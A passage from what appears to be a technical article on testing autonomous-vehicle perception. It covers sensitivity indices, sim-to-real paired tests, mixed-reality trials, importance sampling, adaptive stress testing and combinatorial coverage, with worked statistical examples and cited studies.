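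The formulas also assume that the factors are independent, but weather and light are not. Suppose half of the drives are still in fog and half at night, but 40% of all drives are on foggy nights, 40% on clear days, 10% on foggy days and 10% on clear nights. The first-order formula then gives 0.75 for fog and 0.69 for night. These add up to 1.44, so they can no longer be shares of the variance. Each index includes part of the other factor's effect, because fog usually comes with darkness.

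A full factorial grid avoids the correlation by testing every combination equally often, including implausible ones. The NIST grid has as many scenarios with heavy rain from a cloudless sky as from a cloudy one, and its rainy-night failure occurred in one of the cloudless scenarios.

### Choosing the output

Variance may also be the wrong measure for safety. In *New sensitivity analysis subordinated to a contrast*, Fort, Klein and Rachdi (2018) show that Sobol indices suit questions about the average but can mislead about extremes. In one example, the output is the sum of a random positive number and a random negative number whose distributions mirror each other. Both have a Sobol index of 0.5, but the positive number accounts for almost all of the sensitivity at very high values of the output.

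One proposal is to match the index to the quantity of interest. If the question is whether the output exceeds a limit, the tester replaces the output with 1 when it does and 0 otherwise, then computes Sobol indices for the new variable. In the example, with a limit of 0.25 on the miss rate, only fog at night counts as a failure. Fog, night and their interaction then each account for one third of the variance, so night is as important as fog.

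### Factors that nobody varied

The indices in the example divide up only the variation that the test produced. The tester never varied the camera lens, so the indices add up to 1 even if a dirty lens causes more misses than fog. An index can also be unreliable if the simulator represents the factor badly. For example, an index for simplified fog may not hold for real fog.

Scoring individual pedestrians instead of miss rates gives some indication of what the analysis leaves out. If each pedestrian counts as 1 when missed and 0 when detected, the variance in the example is 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.141. Fog, night and their interaction explain 0.0371 of this, or 26%. The other 74% is variation among pedestrians in the same weather and light, due to distance, clothing, posture, background and chance.

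## Paired tests of the same scenes in simulation and in reality

Simulated results about fog, glare or a half-hidden pedestrian apply to real roads only if the perception network responds to the simulated scene as it would to the real one. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the results of a simulated test and its real counterpart. Researchers measure it most directly with paired tests.

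Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways the gap between simulation and reality can mislead testers. False confidence arises when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, so a dangerous fault can reach the road. A false alarm arises when the system fails in simulation but passes in reality, and engineers spend time on a fault that exists only in the simulator.

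### High agreement and missed failures

Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios both in simulation and on a test track, with these invented results:

| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Passes in simulation | 15 | 970 | 985 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Simulation and reality agreed in 975 of 1,000 cases (97.5%), but the simulation missed 15 of the 20 real failures (75%), and 10 of its 15 alarms were false. A simulator that passed every scenario would agree with reality in 98% of cases. Real failures are rare, so cases where both tests pass dominate the total.

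Testers need to report the share of real failures that the simulator does not reproduce, and they need many real failures to estimate it. A simulator that misses 10% of real failures has a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of reproducing 29 independent ones in a row. To conclude with 95% confidence that a simulator misses fewer than 10%, testers would therefore need at least 29 independent real failures, all of them reproduced.

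Paired tests can also agree perfectly when the simulator is poor, if the scenarios are easy. In the earlier example of a pedestrian who appears 30 metres ahead of a car driving at 30 km/h, the network has 1.3 seconds to detect her. If it takes 0.3 seconds in simulation and 0.9 in reality, the car stops in time in both tests. If it takes 1.2 seconds in simulation and 1.4 in reality, the car stops in simulation but hits her in reality, although the detection times differ by only a third as much.

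### What testers can compare

A paired test can compare several things, listed here from the weakest claim to the strongest:

| Compared | Typical measure | What may differ even if this agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Pixel error, structural similarity | The network's response to them |
| Network output | Overlap of boxes, difference in steering angle | The reasons for the output |
| Internal features | Distance between the network's intermediate values | Which parts of the image decide the output |
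| Evidence used | Difference between maps of the decisive image regions | How the car drives |
| Safety outcome | Collision, smallest distance, pass or fail | The outcome in other scenarios |

A simulated test and its real counterpart can have the same safety outcome but differ in other ways. For example, the car may stop in time in both even though the detector worked well in one and badly in the other, and that difference could matter in a slightly harder scenario.

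Few studies connect these levels. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 peer-reviewed studies published since 2018, selected from 4,195 publications. Of the 235, 103 only try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, 56 only measure it, and 76 do both. They sort the main metrics into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies use metrics from more than one family, nine use at least three, and three use all four. Even these 61 may not trace how a difference in the images changes the driving and then the verdict.

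Perception is a research target in 105 studies, of which 56 concern cameras alone, 23 lidar alone and 10 radar alone. The most common perception measures are detection rates (30 studies) and average precision (27). Only 34 of the 235 studies report safety outcomes such as collisions. Three studies used chambers that produce artificial fog, rain or spray, where researchers can test a real sensor repeatedly in the same bad weather.

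Of the 103 studies that only try to reduce the gap, 15 do not substantively test whether their method works. Four fifths of all the studies report no public data or code, so their pairs are hard to pool into a larger table. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared benchmarks that report all four cells and separate routine scenarios from those close to the pass mark. Their search covered one database of academic literature, so it missed unpublished comparisons by companies.

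### Simulated failures on a test track

NIST's real drives had no matching simulated runs. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) replayed individual simulated cases with a full-size car running Baidu's Apollo software in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. In each case, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and then continued.

1. The team built a virtual copy of a test track in California from lidar scans and photographs.
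2. It simulated 1,294 cases, varying when the pedestrian started, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she hesitated. A case counted as unsafe if she came within 2.5 metres of the car's centre, and about 2% did.
3. It chose seven cases for the track: two unsafe ones, three safe ones close to the unsafe region and two clearly safe ones.
4. It ran these seven cases 23 times in total, with a dummy on a motor-driven platform as the pedestrian.

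| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 runs | 3 runs |
| Safe in simulation | 1 run | 14 runs |

The verdicts agreed in 19 of 23 runs (83%), and five of the six unsafe track runs came from cases that the simulation had flagged. The team drew a third of its track runs from the 2% of cases that were unsafe in simulation, so these results don't show that simulation finds five sixths of all real failures.

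If the same rates held for all 1,294 cases, 2% × 5/8 = 1.3% would be unsafe in both tests, and 98% × 1/15 = 6.5% would be unsafe on the track after passing in simulation. The simulation would miss roughly 84% of the real failures. That figure is probably too high, because ten of the fifteen "safe" runs came from cases near the unsafe region. It is also very uncertain, because the 1/15 rate rests on a single unsafe run. The experiment supports using simulation to find cases worth testing on a track, but it cannot show how many failures the simulation misses.

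Repeated runs of the same case also differed, and in one case the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation probably came from the equipment, since a person started the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown. To separate such timing errors from the gap between simulation and reality, the team took the actual timing from four track runs and simulated each run five times. On a measure that averages differences in position and timing along the path, the real runs differed from their simulated copies by 0.9 to 1.4, and the copies differed from each other by 0.2 to 0.4. Most of the difference between track and simulation was therefore not random variation between runs.

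The team also used the recorded data to identify a probable cause for each unsafe track run. They attributed four to a planner that alternated between yielding and driving on, one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path, and one to perception. In the perception case, which was the only collision, the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The paper gives no causes for the simulated failures, so a matching verdict does not show that perception failed in both tests.

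Track tests are also slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes a check that takes less work because it needs no track. The tester writes the failure scenario as a short program, and an algorithm searches a labelled dataset of real recordings for matching scenes. The tester then runs the network on those scenes to see whether the failure persists. This open-loop test works only for situations that someone has recorded. Even when the road users' positions match, the scenes may still differ in lighting or clothing.

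### Comparing the sensor data directly

Other researchers compare perception alone, without the driving. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, Reway and colleagues compared a camera-based object detector's performance on simulated and real driving footage in 2020. A later lidar study, *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*, kept the scenario and the movements of other road users the same in simulation and in reality, so that differences in detection would come from the sensor data. It also published its dataset, which only seven of the 235 studies did.

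Neural reconstructions supply pairs almost automatically, because a tester can render the scene from the recording camera's position and run the detector on both the original photograph and the rendered image. But good agreement on the recorded path does not establish that the detector will behave realistically once the car swerves. The mapping gives a similar warning about learned simulators in general. To check this, the tester needs real images from the new position, like those that Han and colleagues collected.

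Without paired scenes, the cause of a difference between simulated and real results is harder to identify. *DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark that recreates real traffic in simulation, compared vehicle detection on its own simulated images and on nuScenes. Although the simulated sensors were set to match those of nuScenes, performance still dropped across the two datasets. The paper attributes the drop mainly to the sensor data and less to the surroundings. Because the scenes were different, some of the drop could also come from differences in their difficulty.

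The same paper points out that such losses also occur between real datasets. A detector developed for one car may do worse on data from another car with different sensors, even if both drive through the same junction. So if a network's results change no more between simulation and reality than between two acceptable real cameras, the remaining gap may be small enough for some purposes.

Training experiments give another indirect estimate. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) trained detectors on mixtures of real data and data from CARLA's simulated event camera, a sensor that reports brightness changes at each pixel instead of full images. Detection improved almost linearly with the share of real data, with an average slope equivalent to a gain of 0.115 mAP from only simulated to only real data. The simulated data therefore lacked something the detectors needed for real traffic,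 but the experiment does not identify which simulated test results would be wrong.

### A small car in four kinds of test

Small cars let researchers repeat crashes at little cost. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella compared one with its virtual copy in 2023, and the mapping cites their study as evidence that simulated failures may transfer only partially. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, followed this up by replacing one part of reality at a time. They drove the same indoor courses in four ways:

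- in a pure simulation
- with the real car moving on the floor while its driving system received simulated sensor data ("vehicle-in-the-loop")
- with the real car and its real sensor data, into which a program inserted virtual obstacles ("mixed reality")
- with everything real.

They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The other found obstacles by grouping lidar points and then planned a path around them. The hard course had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, and a third course was in a room that the camera network had never seen. The table gives the number of failed runs, meaning collisions or departures from the lane:

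| System and course | Reality | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

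The real car failed seven times and the simulated car five times, but never under the same conditions. The simulator caused false confidence in two rows and false alarms in another. A developer could not have corrected these errors by making the pass mark stricter or more lenient.

The simulated car also moved unrealistically, travelling 30% too far for the same throttle and turning left 45% too tightly. Putting the real car in the loop removed almost all of these errors, but the camera system still failed all five runs on the hard course, so the simulated images probably caused those false alarms. For the lidar system, the team bypassed perception and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The car then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, so the lidar system's four real-world failures had come from perception.

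Mixed reality matched the real failure count in every row. For the camera, the simulator renders only the obstacle, and the program pastes it over the live image. For lidar, the program keeps the nearer of the real and virtual distances at each pixel. If the sensor measures a wall at 3 metres and the virtual box stands at 1.2 metres, the system receives 1.2 metres. Testers can place virtual obstacles in front of the car without risking a crash into them.

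The mixed images, however, contained the real room, floor and lane markings. If the unfamiliar room caused the camera network's failures, as the authors think likely, a test that included the room could be expected to reproduce them. The method still requires a car and a track, and inserting an obstacle is easier than covering a whole real scene in convincing fog. With three to eight runs per condition, the equal failure counts could partly be luck. The obstacles were stationary, and the lidar system did not use a neural network for perception. The study provides stronger evidence that simulation can be wrong in both directions and that realistic driving physics does not correct this.

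### When two simulators disagree

The mapping cites several studies in which simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. Two methods try to use such differences. *Digital siblings* combines the predictions of several simulators, and *MultiSim* searches for failures across them. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that these methods' reported benefits do not show that simulators which agree with each other also agree with reality. The reference used to evaluate *Digital siblings* was itself a virtual copy of a small car. A second simulator costs less than a test track, so developers may still be tempted to treat agreement between two simulators as confirmation.

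Suppose each of two simulators misses half of all real failures. If their misses are independent, together they miss only a quarter. If neither simulates motion blur and blur causes the missed failures, they miss the same half, and the second simulator catches no failures that the first missed. Testers cannot tell these cases apart without real tests.

Disagreement between simulators is more informative. If one predicts a collision and the other a safe stop under identical conditions, at least one is wrong, so the case is a good candidate for a track test. Testers should repeat both runs first, because results can vary between runs. In the experiment by Fremont and colleagues, five simulations with identical settings produced different paths. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from the driving software or its connection to the simulator.

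### Matching outputs from different evidence

A network can give the same output for a real and a synthetic image for different reasons. It might steer by the lane markings in one and by an artefact in the sky in the other. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, try to detect such differences with decisive-feature fidelity (DFF), a measure that compares the parts of each image that would have to change for the network's output to change.

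To compute an evidence map for an image x, a program leaves the network's weights fixed and proceeds as follows:

1. Reduce the network's output to one number s(x), such as the predicted steering value or the average probability that a pixel is drivable road.
2. Set a target t that differs from s(x) by 0.1.
3. Adjust the pixels step by step to obtain an altered image x′ that minimises

   (s(x′) − t)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′).

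The first term moves the output towards the target, the second keeps the changes small, and the third penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which prevents speckle. The search takes 60 or 80 steps, depending on the network.
4. Keep the version with the smallest change to the image among those that achieved at least 80% of the desired change in output.
5. Record how much each pixel changed, averaged over the colour channels, and average these values over a grid of 16 × 16 cells.

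Repeating this for the synthetic image gives a second map, and

DFF = (1/256) Σ (Mᵣₑₐₗ − Mₛᵧₙₜₕ)²,

where M is the value of a cell and the sum runs over all 256 cells. Despite the name, a lower value means higher fidelity. Suppose the real image has a value of 0.04 in one cell on a lane marking and zero elsewhere, while the synthetic image has 0.04 in one cell in the sky. The DFF is then (0.04² + 0.04²)/256 = 0.0000125. If both maps had the 0.04 in the same cell, it would be zero.

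The team used 96 photographs from KITTI as the real images. Virtual KITTI 2 recreates the same drives with the same camera path, so each photograph has a virtual counterpart. Ten image generators produced synthetic versions from the virtual scenes' layouts. The team tested three networks on every pair: one that predicts steering, one that marks drivable road and one that marks lane lines.

If output agreement guaranteed similar evidence, high agreement would go with a low DFF, and the rank correlation between them would be strongly negative. It was close to zero, above all on 60 further pairs from two scenes that the generators had not trained on:

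| Network | Correlation, main scenes | Correlation, held-out scenes | Agreement between two explanation methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.22 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Drivable road | −0.14 | −0.05 | 0.87 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

All three confidence intervals for the held-out scenes include zero. Distances between the networks' internal features also predicted DFF poorly, with correlations of at most 0.20 in absolute value. Image similarity was generally a poor predictor of DFF too, though the correlation for drivable road on the held-out scenes was −0.41.

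The last column of the table shows how uncertain the measure is. The team computed evidence maps with a second method, which measures how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output. The two methods ranked the pairs similarly for drivable road. They hardly agreed for steering and lane lines, so at least one method does not measure the evidence reliably. An unreliable measure would correlate weakly with anything, so the result for drivable road is the most convincing of the three.

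A control experiment shows that DFF can detect a real difference in evidence, at least for steering. The team trained one copy of the steering network to base its answer on a small patch placed in the top left of the image, and another copy to ignore the patch and use the road. On test images where the patch gave the original network's answer, both copies agreed with the original equally well (0.66 on a scale up to 1). But the DFF between the original and the copy that used the patch was 2.1 times the DFF between the original and the copy that used the road. Similar controls for the other two networks did not work. When the team replaced all the steering network's trained weights with random ones, the evidence map still had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the original map, so part of the map reflects the image rather than what the network learned.

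The outputs in the main experiment did not agree well to begin with, with average agreement of 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for drivable road and 0.12 for lane lines, each on a scale up to 1. The study is therefore less informative about the case that matters most to a tester, in which a good simulator reproduces the output almost exactly. By the study's own ranking, 14.8% of the comparisons combined high apparent fidelity with a large difference in evidence, barely more than the 13.5% expected if the two were unrelated.

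The team also tried to use the measure to improve the generators. One generator was trained only to reproduce the virtual images. For the other nine, training also rewarded agreement in the networks' outputs, in the evidence maps, or in the importance of object classes such as road and sky. None of the nine had a significantly lower DFF than the first generator, and the three that targeted the steering network produced visibly broken images. An earlier study by some of the same team had found that a simpler form of adjustment helped. The new experiment changed both the training and the test, so it is unclear why it failed.

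The study used only single images from one camera and did not test driving. Nobody has yet shown that scenes with a high DFF lead to more failures on the road. Safaei and colleagues therefore propose using the measure to select suspicious scenes for review, and a low value is not enough to certify a simulator. Each map takes about a second to compute, so screening takes little computing time.

### Calibrating sensors and translating images

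Sensor calibration adjusts the simulated camera until its images resemble those of a real one. Hagn (2024), in *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, added lens and exposure effects to synthetic street scenes. He tuned their settings with a measure based on the earth mover's distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another. This improved a pixel-labelling network's cross-domain performance by more than 7%. The measure also predicted performance on the real target data better than the Fréchet inception distance, a common score for the realism of generated images. These results show that calibration makes synthetic images more useful for training, but not whether a fixed network passes and fails the same scenarios in simulation and in reality.

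Image translation makes simulated data look more like real recordings. The lidar versions that Haghighi and colleagues describe treat the point cloud as an image seen from above. Of the 235 studies in the mapping, 41 generate or modify sensor data or scene content in this or a similar way. It is hard to judge whether translation helps. Safaei and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lambertenghi and Stocco in which image-quality scores for translated images did not consistently correspond to how perception behaved.

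In their data, the generator whose images were closest to the virtual originals had the lowest agreement on drivable road (0.38), while one of the three broken generators had the highest (0.58). This may be partly because the image score compares a generated image with its virtual original, while the output score compares it with the real photograph. A developer who chose a generator by either score alone could pick a poor one.

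Any evidence that a remedy works can also become outdated, because retraining the network, replacing a sensor or updating the simulator can open a gap between simulation and reality that earlier paired tests did not show. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest research into which results remain valid after such a change, so that developers do not have to repeat every paired test.

Testers can also accept the gap and correct for it statistically. The mapping describes a method called *Sim2Val* that does this with control variates, a standard technique for reducing the uncertainty of an estimate. In its basic form, testers run a small number of paired tests and a much larger number of simulations, then compute

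corrected failure rate = R + β(S − Sₚ).

R is the real failure rate in the pairs, Sₚ is the simulated rate in the same pairs, S is the simulated rate in the large campaign, and β depends on how closely the paired results vary together. In the invented table at the start, R is 2%, Sₚ is 1.5% and β is 0.32. If S is 2.5%, the corrected rate is 2% + 0.32 × (2.5% − 1.5%) ≈ 2.3%.

With a very large simulation campaign, this multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. A correlation of 0.9 would cut the number of real tests needed by 81%. In the invented table, the correlation is only 0.28 despite the 97.5% agreement, so the simulator would cut the number by about 8%.

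## How much the tests cover and what failure rates they can support

Correcting a simulated failure rate requires data on real failures, and serious failures are rare. A test fleet may drive for years without a death. Testers can use that record to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, but the bound shrinks slowly and applies only to the software and conditions tested.

### The rule of three

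Random testing draws trials from the conditions of actual use, in the proportions in which they occur. Let p be the probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, n of them all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

If a detector passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound p on its failure rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. For example, if a detector finds the pedestrian in each of 3,000 independent scenes, its miss rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

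In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) apply this calculation to miles driven. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that its death rate is no higher, an automated fleet would have to drive 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Reported injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so the same fleet would need only two months, or 3.9 million miles without an injury, to show that its injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

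Even cars with half the human death rate would probably not complete the required 275 million miles without a death. The expected number of deaths over that distance is 1.5, and the chance of none is only 22%. A single death raises the required distance to 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculate that, for a fleet that does have fatal crashes, estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of demonstrating any improvement takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet of a hundred.

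The rule also requires independent trials. If frames are correlated as assumed earlier, the 6,000 frames of the nuScenes validation set are equivalent to only about 290 independent frames, so a perfect score on them would bound the miss rate at 1% rather than the 0.05% that 6,000 independent frames would give.

### What a driving log has to record

Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from coarse failure data, even when they try to use it cautiously. They consider a program that checks each driving plan and either allows it or intervenes. In their invented example, the program makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed hazards. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor could not rule out four missed hazards.

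The failure rate also depends on which decisions are counted in the denominator. If only 200 of the 50,000 decisions called for an intervention, the program missed 1% of the hazards, although 99.992% of its decisions were correct.

An intervention also makes it harder to establish the right answer. If the car brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct from the log what would have happened without the braking, and Salako and Muhammad note that the result depends on the analysts' model.

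### Evidence from an earlier software version

A retrained network is a new system under test, so strictly its count of failure-free miles starts again at zero. To drive the 275 million miles with a hundred cars, a developer would have to leave the software unchanged for 12.5 years.

The roads and traffic would also have to stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor agrees with the safety engineer Phil Koopman that such assumptions are "normally wrong", but still finds the calculation useful as a best case. A safety claim that fails even when every past mile counts is certainly too optimistic.

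Developers usually know something about a car's safety before road testing begins. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) combines this knowledge with the test mileage through conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the prior evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the car meets its target. Many probability distributions fit that statement, so the method updates them with the test results and reports the least favourable outcome. Salako and Muhammad describe extensions that carry evidence over from an earlier version of the car. Some of these extensions assume that the change was an improvement.

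Old evidence loses value quickly as the software is updated. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that version 1 meets the target and 90% sure that version 2 is no worse. In the worst case the two doubts add up, which leaves 85% confidence that version 2 meets the target. After five such updates, only 45% confidence is guaranteed.

Reliability growth models instead extrapolate from a failure rate that falls across versions. The 2019 paper fits them to 51 months of takeovers by Waymo's test drivers. But Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, warn that nobody can trust such models in advance, and that they are especially problematic for highly reliable software.

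### Importance sampling

Most random drives are uneventful, so testers can save runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur. Importance sampling then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for this. If a situation x has probability p(x) in real traffic and q(x) in the test, each failure in it counts as

w(x) = p(x)/q(x),

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

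Suppose a low sun on a wet road occurs in 0.1% of drives. A tester simulates it in 500 of 1,000 runs and observes 100 failures, all in that condition. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002, or 2 failures in 10,000 drives. Random sampling would need about 625,000 runs for the same precision.

The weight depends on the assumed frequency. If the condition really occurs in 0.5% of drives, the true rate is 10 in 10,000. The usual error bar, here from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 10,000, doesn't include this uncertainty, and running more simulations narrows the bar without correcting the assumed frequency.

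None of the 500 ordinary runs failed, but each has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, so a single failure would have added 20 in 10,000 to the estimate, ten times the existing total. By the rule of three, 500 runs without a failure can only bound the failure rate in ordinary conditions at 3/500, or 0.6%. The estimate is therefore precise for failures in low sun on wet roads but establishes little about the other 99.9% of drives.

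### Learned adversarial traffic

A whole drive contains far too many decisions by other road users for a tester to choose the test frequencies by hand. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, train a neural network to choose them. Their method works as follows:

1. A traffic model, built from recorded driving, gives the normal probability of every manoeuvre by every surrounding vehicle.
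2. At critical moments, the network picks the probability with which the most dangerous neighbouring vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. All other vehicles drive normally.
3. If the car crashes, the program multiplies the ratios of normal to test probability over all steps of the drive. For instance, if a cut-in normally has a probability of 0.001 and the network raised it to 0.1, a crash after this one change counts as 0.01.

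Ordinary training failed because crashes are so rare that uneventful moments far outnumbered the informative ones. The team therefore trained the network only on critical moments, which excluded 99.78% of all time steps in the main experiment.

That experiment simulated a car driving 400 metres on a two-lane highway. In normal traffic, the car crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million drives. The team wanted to estimate this rate to within 30% with 90% confidence, which takes about (1.645/0.3)² = 30 crashes, or 190 million drives in normal traffic. With the trained traffic, 91,000 drives were enough on average, about 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed in 0.32% of these drives, so each crash was given an average weight of about 1/20,000 to estimate the rate in normal traffic.

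The team also ran both tests for longer, with 234 million normal drives and 3.15 million hostile ones. The weighted results matched the normal ones on total crash rate, crash types and severities. This direct check is the study's main strength. It also showed that one variant of the method, which collected its training data with the policy it was still learning, generated traffic with too low a crash rate. A tester without so many normal drives for comparison could have missed this error.

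Importance sampling gives the right average only if every situation that can cause a crash has some chance of appearing in the test. Errors in the traffic model also carry over into the result. Feng and colleagues varied the traffic and the shape of the road. Their simulated traffic consists of positions and speeds, so the 2,100-fold saving doesn't apply to glare, fog or half-hidden pedestrians. They suggest adding weather, but this would require data on how often each kind of weather occurs.

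*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied importance sampling to a complete driving system, including learned perception, in a highway scenario. Random sampling took 2 to 20 times as much effort. The gains from the two studies are not directly comparable, because the possible saving depends on how rare the failure is. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) applies the weighting to perception itself, using a perception error model to decide which errors to simulate more often in each driving situation.

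### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing tries to find the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail, but it does not estimate how often failures occur. A search program adds disturbances step by step. It receives the logarithm of each disturbance's probability as a reward, and a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sequence with the highest total reward is the most probable one that causes a failure.

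*How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to a lidar system that detects vehicles, tracks them and predicts their paths. In a small demonstration, every lidar point on one vehicle had a 10% chance of disappearing, so each additional missing point made a disturbance nine times less likely. The search left the first steps untouched and then removed 15 points from the front of the vehicle. The detector's estimate of the vehicle's heading turned by almost 180 degrees, and the system predicted that the vehicle would drive in the opposite direction.

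For the main experiment, the team added simulated rain to 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes. A failure meant losing a vehicle, misplacing it by more than 2 metres, or getting its final position wrong by more than 15 metres in all five of the most confident predictions. In heavy rain, random sampling found a failure in 25.1% of scenes and the search found one in 51.2%. In lighter rain, the figures were 22.1% and 31.7%. An attack designed to remove the lidar points most important to the detector found failures in 69.1% of scenes. However, its local disturbances were about 200 times as large as those of the heavy-rain search and did not follow any model of rain.

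The 51.2% is the share of scenes in which the program found any failure in up to 2,000 search iterations, not the system's failure rate in rain. Developers can use the result to decide what to repair, but they need weights, as in importance sampling, to turn it into a failure rate.

### Whether targeted tests find the faults that matter

In scenario-based testing, testers pick demanding situations from each category instead of waiting for them to occur. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare this with random testing for a car with a single fault, which developers repair if a test reveals it, and find that neither method is always better.

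Take a fault that causes a failure in one of 10,000 drives, and a budget of 1,000 tests. The scenario-based tester divides the tests equally among 20 categories:

| Where the fault lies | Failures within that category | Random tests find it | Scenario-based tests find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A category with 0.1% of all drives | 10% | 9.5% | 99.5% |
| A category with 50% of all drives | 0.02% | 9.5% | 1.0% |

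If the fault is in a rare category, the scenario-based tester runs 50 tests there and the random tester runs about one. If it is in a common category, the scenario-based tester still runs 50, but the random tester runs 500. Running the same number of tests in every category therefore favours finding faults in rare ones. A tester who knows how often each category occurs can divide the tests differently, but only among categories that someone has already identified.

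### Dividing an operational design domain into parameters

To measure coverage, testers need a list of conditions, which they derive by splitting the ODD into parameters. Feng and colleagues cite a scheme with six layers: the shape of the road, its signs and rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. Each layer contains several parameters, each with a set of values. Dataset developers use similar lists. Abbaspour and colleagues describe requirements for weather, light, road type and the distance driven in different countries. They also describe a planning method meant to fill the remaining gaps with as little driving as possible.

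A full factorial grid like NIST's is impractical for so many parameters, since 20 parameters with three values each have about 3.5 billion combinations (3²⁰).

Combinatorial testing reduces the number by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. Take four parameters with three values each, which gives 81 combinations. There are six ways to choose two of the parameters and nine pairs of values for each choice, so there are 54 pairs. One test covers six of them. The following nine tests cover each pair exactly once:

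| Test | Weather | Light | Road | Road user ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Day | Motorway | Car |
| 2 | Clear | Dusk | City | Cyclist |
| 3 | Clear | Night | Rural | Pedestrian |
| 4 | Rain | Day | City | Pedestrian |
| 5 | Rain | Dusk | Rural | Car |
| 6 | Rain | Night | Motorway | Cyclist |
| 7 | Fog | Day | Rural | Cyclist |
| 8 | Fog | Dusk | Motorway | Pedestrian |
| 9 | Fog | Night | City | Car |

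The saving grows with the number of parameters. For the 20 parameters above, 64 tests with randomly chosen values would leave an average of less than one of the 1,710 pairs uncovered. A program that picks the values systematically needs fewer tests.

The nine tests include fog at night, but only with a car ahead. A detector that misses pedestrians on foggy nights would pass all of them, because this failure depends on three values at once. The tests cover 100% of the pairs but only 33% of the 108 triples and 11% of the full combinations, so a report that gives only "100% coverage" leaves out the most important information. Covering all the triples takes 27 tests.

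The choice of values is also partly arbitrary, as Zhao and colleagues point out for continuous parameters. If "low sun" means anything from 0 to 30 degrees above the horizon, one test at 25 degrees counts as covering it, even if the camera is blinded only below 10. Splitting the range into three would reduce the reported coverage even with the same tests. Full coverage by any of these measures does not establish the failure rate, because the measures don't account for how often each combination occurs or how reliably the car handles it.

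### Rare pedestrians and weak spots

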